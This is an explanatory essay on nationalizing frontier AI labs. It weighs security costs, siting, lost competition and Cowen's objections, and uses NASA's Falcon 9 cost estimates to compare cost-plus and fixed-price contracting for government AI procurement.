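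Some protection is cheap. Harris and Harris describe a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months, and a defense against it that would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Capability per dollar also doesn't account for the value of security. If a foreign state steals a model, it benefits from research it didn't pay for, and the original developer loses its lead. Private labs face the same threat and may have to adopt many of the same measures, so only the additional burden of a state project counts against it.

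### Where to build, and what happens without rivals

Harris and Harris would put the data centers on empty land far from cities, which makes spying harder and limits the harm to residents if someone attacks. Congress may prefer other sites, because its members like to bring federal projects to their own states, and spreading the work can win enough votes to keep a project going. A company, by contrast, can choose a site based only on its power supply. Harris and Harris also want funding that doesn't expire at the end of each fiscal year, because a project that had to wait for every budget agreement couldn't order chips reliably. Congress seldom grants such funding because doing so gives up some of its control.

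Merging the labs would also end the rivalry between them. Anthropic and OpenAI risk losing customers to each other if they pursue a poor idea for long. A single project would still face Chinese competitors, but its leaders couldn't easily tell whether another American team would have done better with the same chips. In South Korea, such a comparison showed that the newcomer Motif had outperformed better-supported teams on the outside index.

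A government that picks one organization too early may also pick the wrong one. Cato Institute (2026) makes this argument against state shares in AI companies, comparing AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, when nobody could have known which companies would succeed. A single project can keep some competition within it. The Manhattan Project, for example, developed several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. But keeping several teams on separate approaches gives up part of the savings from a merger.

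### Cowen's case against nationalization

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against nationalizing AI in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a March 2026 column in The Free Press. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he thinks nationalization would hand the lead to America's competitors. Private companies built the strongest models, and governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software.

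The evidence from national laboratories and state institutes supports him. No government body has trained a model at the frontier, and AuroraGPT failed at the kind of large software project he has in mind. But this argument is strongest against a project with government managers and employees, which neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris and Harris recommend. Aschenbrenner can reply that the same researchers would use the same software under contract. He points out that Boeing developed the B-29 bomber for the military during the Second World War, at a higher cost than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it learned from its military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

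This reply answers the objection about who does the work, but not the one about incentives. Boeing had rivals that could win the next contract, while a joint venture of all the leading labs would have no domestic rivals. The government would then have to rely on the terms of the contract, instead of competition, to keep the venture efficient, which depends on officials knowing what the work should cost.

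Cowen also objects that a government could abuse the power, however efficient the project was. In the closing passage of the column, which he quotes in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes "the bad guy itself". Aschenbrenner fears unelected executives more and trusts courts, laws and the military chain of command to restrain the government. A more efficient project would not settle this disagreement. Cowen does want the military to benefit from private advances through careful procurement, so the two are closer on how the government should buy AI than the word "nationalization" suggests.

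### What Falcon 9 cost, and what NASA would have paid

Spaceflight allows a rare comparison between two ways of buying nearly the same thing. SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket while working with NASA on cargo deliveries to the International Space Station. NASA then estimated what the rocket would have cost under the agency's usual purchasing arrangements.

NASA has traditionally used cost-plus contracts for new spacecraft. The government pays the contractor's actual costs plus a fee, so if the work is harder than expected, the government covers the extra cost. Under a fixed-price contract, the company gets an agreed sum and bears any overrun. Suppose a company expects a job to cost $100 million and wants a profit of $12.5 million. If the cost rises to $150 million, the government pays $162.5 million under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it still pays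 $112.5 million, and the company loses $37.5 million.

A fixed price gives a company a strong reason to save money, though the company may also cut corners or demand a higher price for the risk. Cost-plus contracts make sense when nobody can predict the cost, because few companies would accept the work at a fixed price. In return, the government usually insists on detailed oversight, which adds to the cost.

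NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) estimated the rocket's cost using a statistical model of past space projects. SpaceX had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9 and another $90 million on its smaller predecessor, Falcon 1. Some of the Falcon 1 spending also helped Falcon 9. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* reports that NASA verified both amounts.

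| NASA's estimate | Type of contract | Cost in 2010 dollars | Compared with SpaceX's $390 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, NASA's usual approach | cost-plus | $3,977 million | 10.2 times |
| Original, more commercial approach | cost-plus | $1,695 million | 4.3 times |
| Revised after a visit to SpaceX | cost-plus | $1,383 million | 3.5 times |
| Revised after a visit to SpaceX | fixed-price | $443 million | 1.1 times |

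The well-known tenfold difference comes from the original estimate. NASA's staff later learned that SpaceX had reused more of Falcon 1 and used more off-the-shelf parts than they had assumed, and they corrected several errors in the weights. The revised cost-plus estimate is still three times the fixed-price one. But only the cost-plus estimate includes the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for surprises, which total $483 million. Without these items, the cost-plus estimate is about twice the fixed-price one.

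Even this smaller ratio partly reflects NASA's modeling assumptions for the fixed-price case, which included stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management and no government oversight. The contract may encourage these conditions but can't guarantee them. The fixed-price estimate came close to SpaceX's actual spending, but NASA made it after visiting the company, so it wasn't an independent prediction. SpaceX gave other reasons for its low costs, including a small workforce and doing most of the work itself. It estimated that it could do work for 20 to 33% of what it paid subcontractors.

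Falcon 9 was also one of the successes. NASA paid another company, Rocketplane Kistler, which dropped out early, and the cargo program's public cost grew from a planned $500 million to about $800 million. Even counting the money for Kistler, Zapata finds the program much cheaper. SpaceX's cargo deliveries cost NASA about $89,000 per kilogram in 2017 dollars, including failed flights, compared with an estimated $272,000 if the Space Shuttle had made them.

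### What a government could buy from the labs

The comparison favors buying a result over directing its production. Under its usual contracts, NASA prescribes much of the design, supervises the work and owns the hardware that a company's employees build. In the cargo program, it specified what it needed delivered and paid companies as they reached agreed milestones. Both approaches used public money, so Falcon 9 is not evidence that public money is wasteful. NASA put $396 million into SpaceX's rocket and its Dragon capsule and got a supply service it needed. SpaceX added $454 million of its own, partly because it could sell launches to other customers.

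The government makes up an even smaller share of AI labs' customers, and the labs already pay for their own research. That makes it easier to agree on a fixed price, at least for models close to those they already sell. For example, an agency could pay an agreed sum for a version of an existing model that runs on a classified network, without supervising how the lab trained it.

The agency would find it harder to specify what a model should do than what a rocket should do. A rocket either delivers its cargo or doesn't, but a developer can train a model to score well on a known test without making it much more useful. The agency would need secret tests and people who could judge the results. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI already do this work. Falcon 9 also relied on principles that engineers had understood for decades. No company could sensibly quote a fixed price for an AI capability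 that nobody has demonstrated, so a government that wanted one would have to bear some of the risk of failure.
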